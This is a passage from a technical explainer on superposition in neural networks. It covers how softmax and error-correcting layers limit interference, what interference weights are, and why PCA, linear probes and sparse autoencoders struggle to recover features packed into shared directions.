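The unembedding gives each token a direction and takes its dot product with the final residual stream. The result is the token's score, or logit, z_i. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

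p_i = e^{z_i} / Σ_j e^{z_j}.

Softmax filters interference by comparing tokens with one another. If the final vector in the pentagon points along token 1's arrow, the scores are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and token 1 has a probability of only 43%. Making the vector ten times as long multiplies every score by ten and raises that probability to 99.8%. Scaling helps because softmax depends on the differences between scores, which grow with the vector's length. It could not help a linear readout because it left the ratio of signal to interference unchanged.

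This filter also fails when certain features occur together. Suppose the next token should be either token 1 or token 3, with equal probability. Their arrows lie on either side of token 2's arrow, so a vector halfway between them points along token 2's arrow. No vector in the plane makes tokens 1 and 3 the two most likely, because the two arrows nearest to any vector are neighbours.

The unembeddings of real language models provide the most direct evidence of superposition in a transformer, because we know what the features are if we count each token as one. Liu and colleagues examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They concluded from the lengths and overlaps of the token vectors that all four families represent more tokens than they have dimensions. After they rescaled the vectors to length one, the average squared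 overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

This number is close to the lowest possible average when there are many more arrows than dimensions. But random arrows also have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, so the measurement shows that the tokens are well spread out, not that training made them so.

In the same study, the width-dependent part of the models' loss fell approximately as m^{−0.91}, close to the 1/m that its toy model predicts. Shi and colleagues caution that the study measured overlaps only in the unembedding, and that the cause of the falling loss throughout the network has not been established.

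Liu and colleagues suggest that softmax itself may encourage superposition. Under softmax without a bias, a token whose arrow has length zero always has a score of 0, which still gives it some probability. If the correct token has a score of 10 and 49,999 others have a score of 0, the correct token gets a probability of only 31%. If the others have arrows that give them a score of −5 instead, the correct token gets 98.5%. Even a rare token can therefore benefit from a nonzero arrow, because the network can use it to give the token a negative score when another token is correct.

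### How interference builds up over layers

Layers add new interference when they read features and write them along other shared directions. The residual stream adds none by carrying a vector forward.

In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, five features are active at a time, with values of ±1. After one linear readout, each inactive feature has an error of about 0.07. These errors are small, but they make almost all 10,000 readouts nonzero, so the output is no longer sparse. The squares of the readouts add up to about 55 instead of 5. If a second linear layer writes these readouts along new random directions and reads them out again, the typical error grows to about 0.24. After a third pass it is about 0.8, almost as large as the signal.

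Setting small readouts to zero after each pass prevents this. The next layer then receives only five nonzero values, and the error on inactive features returns to about 0.07. Errors on the active features remain, but they add up more slowly and reach about 0.2 after ten passes. Rounding each value to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1 would remove these errors too.

Nonlinear layers can also amplify errors. A neuron that computes ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1) outputs 1 when both features equal 1. If both readouts are too high by 0.01, the output is too high by 0.02. If the error doubles like this in every layer, it reaches 0.64 after six layers, which is too large to distinguish 0 from 1 reliably.

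Hänni and colleagues found that stacking their pair-detecting layers could make errors grow exponentially. They fixed this by adding an error-correction layer after each computing layer, which doubles the depth. The resulting network can imitate a logical circuit with more features per layer than the network has neurons, on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, also clean up between layers. In their construction, a value that should be 1 comes out as at least 3/4, and a value that should be 0 comes out as at most 1/4. Thresholding restores the exact values, so errors do not accumulate at any depth. Two ReLUs are enough to do this for one readout s, because

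ReLU(2s − 0.5) − ReLU(2s − 1.5)

equals 0 when s is at most 1/4 and 1 when s is at least 3/4.

Cleaning requires a clear gap between inputs that have a feature and inputs that don't. Hänni and colleagues show that a flat boundary can separate the two groups but pass so close to both that no single MLP layer can reliably combine the feature with another.

The features also have to stay sparse at every stage. Five active features form ten active pairs, and those ten pairs form 45 pairs of pairs. Li and colleagues point out that a later layer must store the outputs it reads, so it must be wide enough for this larger number of active features.

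These networks show that cleaning can work, but not that trained transformers do it. Hänni and colleagues cite one piece of evidence that transformers do, and they call it weak. Heimersheim and Mendel made small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small and found plateaus, regions where the model's output hardly changed. Error correction would produce such plateaus, but other mechanisms might too.

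### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the apparent connections between features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider how features found in two layers connect. Multiplying the matrices along the path between two features gives a single number, called a virtual weight. Some virtual weights are part of the computation, while others, which the note calls interference weights, exist only because the features share directions.

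The example with two features on a line has four virtual weights, which are the entries of W^T W. Each feature has a weight of 1 to its own readout and −1 to the other's. Setting only the two negative weights to zero would make the ReLU network correct on all four inputs, including the one where both features are active. This is impossible because the resulting matrix would have rank 2 and the bottleneck has only one dimension.

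The note offers two general ways to define interference weights. One compares each virtual weight with the weight the model would have if its features did not have to share dimensions. The other sets a single virtual weight to zero and measures how the loss changes. Removing a weight that matters to the computation raises the loss, whereas removing an interference weight lowers the loss or leaves it about the same.

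Olah and colleagues trained a ReLU output model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, stopping before it fully converged. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself serve the task, and the rest are interference weights. They then trained a second model from a different random start. The useful weights were large and positive in both models, but the interference weights in one did not predict those in the other. *Towards Monosemanticity* had found a similar pattern in the weights from features to output tokens in two one-layer language models, which suggests that real models contain interference weights too.

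Ignoring all the small weights would not solve the problem, because useful and interfering weights can overlap in size. This happened in the language model for a feature that responds to base64, a way of writing data as text. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap in a second toy model, which had to compute a more complicated function of 128 features in 16 dimensions.

Testing every weight is impractical in a large model, because two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion virtual weights between them. The note compares tests that need less computation, such as how often a weight has an effect and how large that effect is on average. It describes its results as very preliminary and advises low confidence in them. It also suggests that interference weights may be a main obstacle to describing a model's computation as a whole, as opposed to its behaviour on one input.

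They are also unsure whether safety researchers can ignore these weights. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. Such a change could activate many features slightly, and their interference could add up in one readout. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. However, Bereska and colleagues found that training networks to resist adversarial examples sometimes increased superposition, as they measured it.

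### What PCA, probes and dictionary methods can find

Researchers often apply PCA to a layer's activations to find out what the layer represents. For a layer with m dimensions, PCA returns at most m perpendicular directions, so it cannot return five feature directions that form a pentagon in a plane. If only one of the five features is active at a time and all are equally common, the activations lie on five rays from the origin. Their variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish them from a round cloud of normally distributed points.

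PCA can also miss rare features, because they add little variance. A researcher who keeps only the largest components may discard such a feature, even if it matters a lot when active. PCA is still useful for finding which subspace a layer uses, and it can reveal shared structure among correlated features, such as the circular arrangement of the months.

A linear probe can find a superposed feature, but its output still contains interference. In the example with 10,000 features, a threshold on the readout detects a feature almost perfectly, but the best linear probe for that feature has an R² of only about 0.1, so the probe's raw output is a poor measure of how strongly the feature is present.

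Interference can also make a probe fail on new combinations of features. Suppose features 1 and 2 point in opposite directions on the line, and a researcher trains a probe for feature 1 on data where the two never occur together. The rule "feature 1 is present if h is above 0.5" makes no mistakes in training, but when both features appear, h is 0 and the probe misses feature 1. More generally, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* explains that a flat boundary between two classes in the space of features need not remain flat after the network compresses that space.

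Even a reliable probe does not show that the network uses the feature. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights lets linear readouts detect every pair of sparse features. A probe could therefore find a combination that no later layer uses. To test for use, a researcher has to change the feature inside the network and see whether the output changes as expected.

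Finding superposed features without knowing them in advance requires an assumption beyond covariance, usually sparsity. Dictionary learning fits a set of directions, usually more than m, so that a few of them can describe each activation.

A sparse autoencoder is a fast form of dictionary learning that computes all its feature values in one step, so some interference can remain. Suppose two neighbouring features in the pentagon have the values 1 and 0.3. With the bias and rescaling that give exact estimates when only one feature is active, the one-step estimates are 1.13 and 0.43. An iterative method first selects the feature with the largest readout, subtracts its contribution, and selects the feature that best explains the remainder. It then fits both values together and recovers 1 and 0.3 exactly.

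Vompa argues that ordinary sparse autoencoders are limited in much the same way as linear readouts, and proposes an autoencoder that refines its estimates over several steps. Transformers can in principle carry out such iterative methods across their layers, so they may be able to use features that a one-step autoencoder cannot recover.

Better decoding helps only if the directions are right. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested sparse methods on synthetic data and on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that learning the directions is the main unsolved problem. Good scores do not guarantee correct directions. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.
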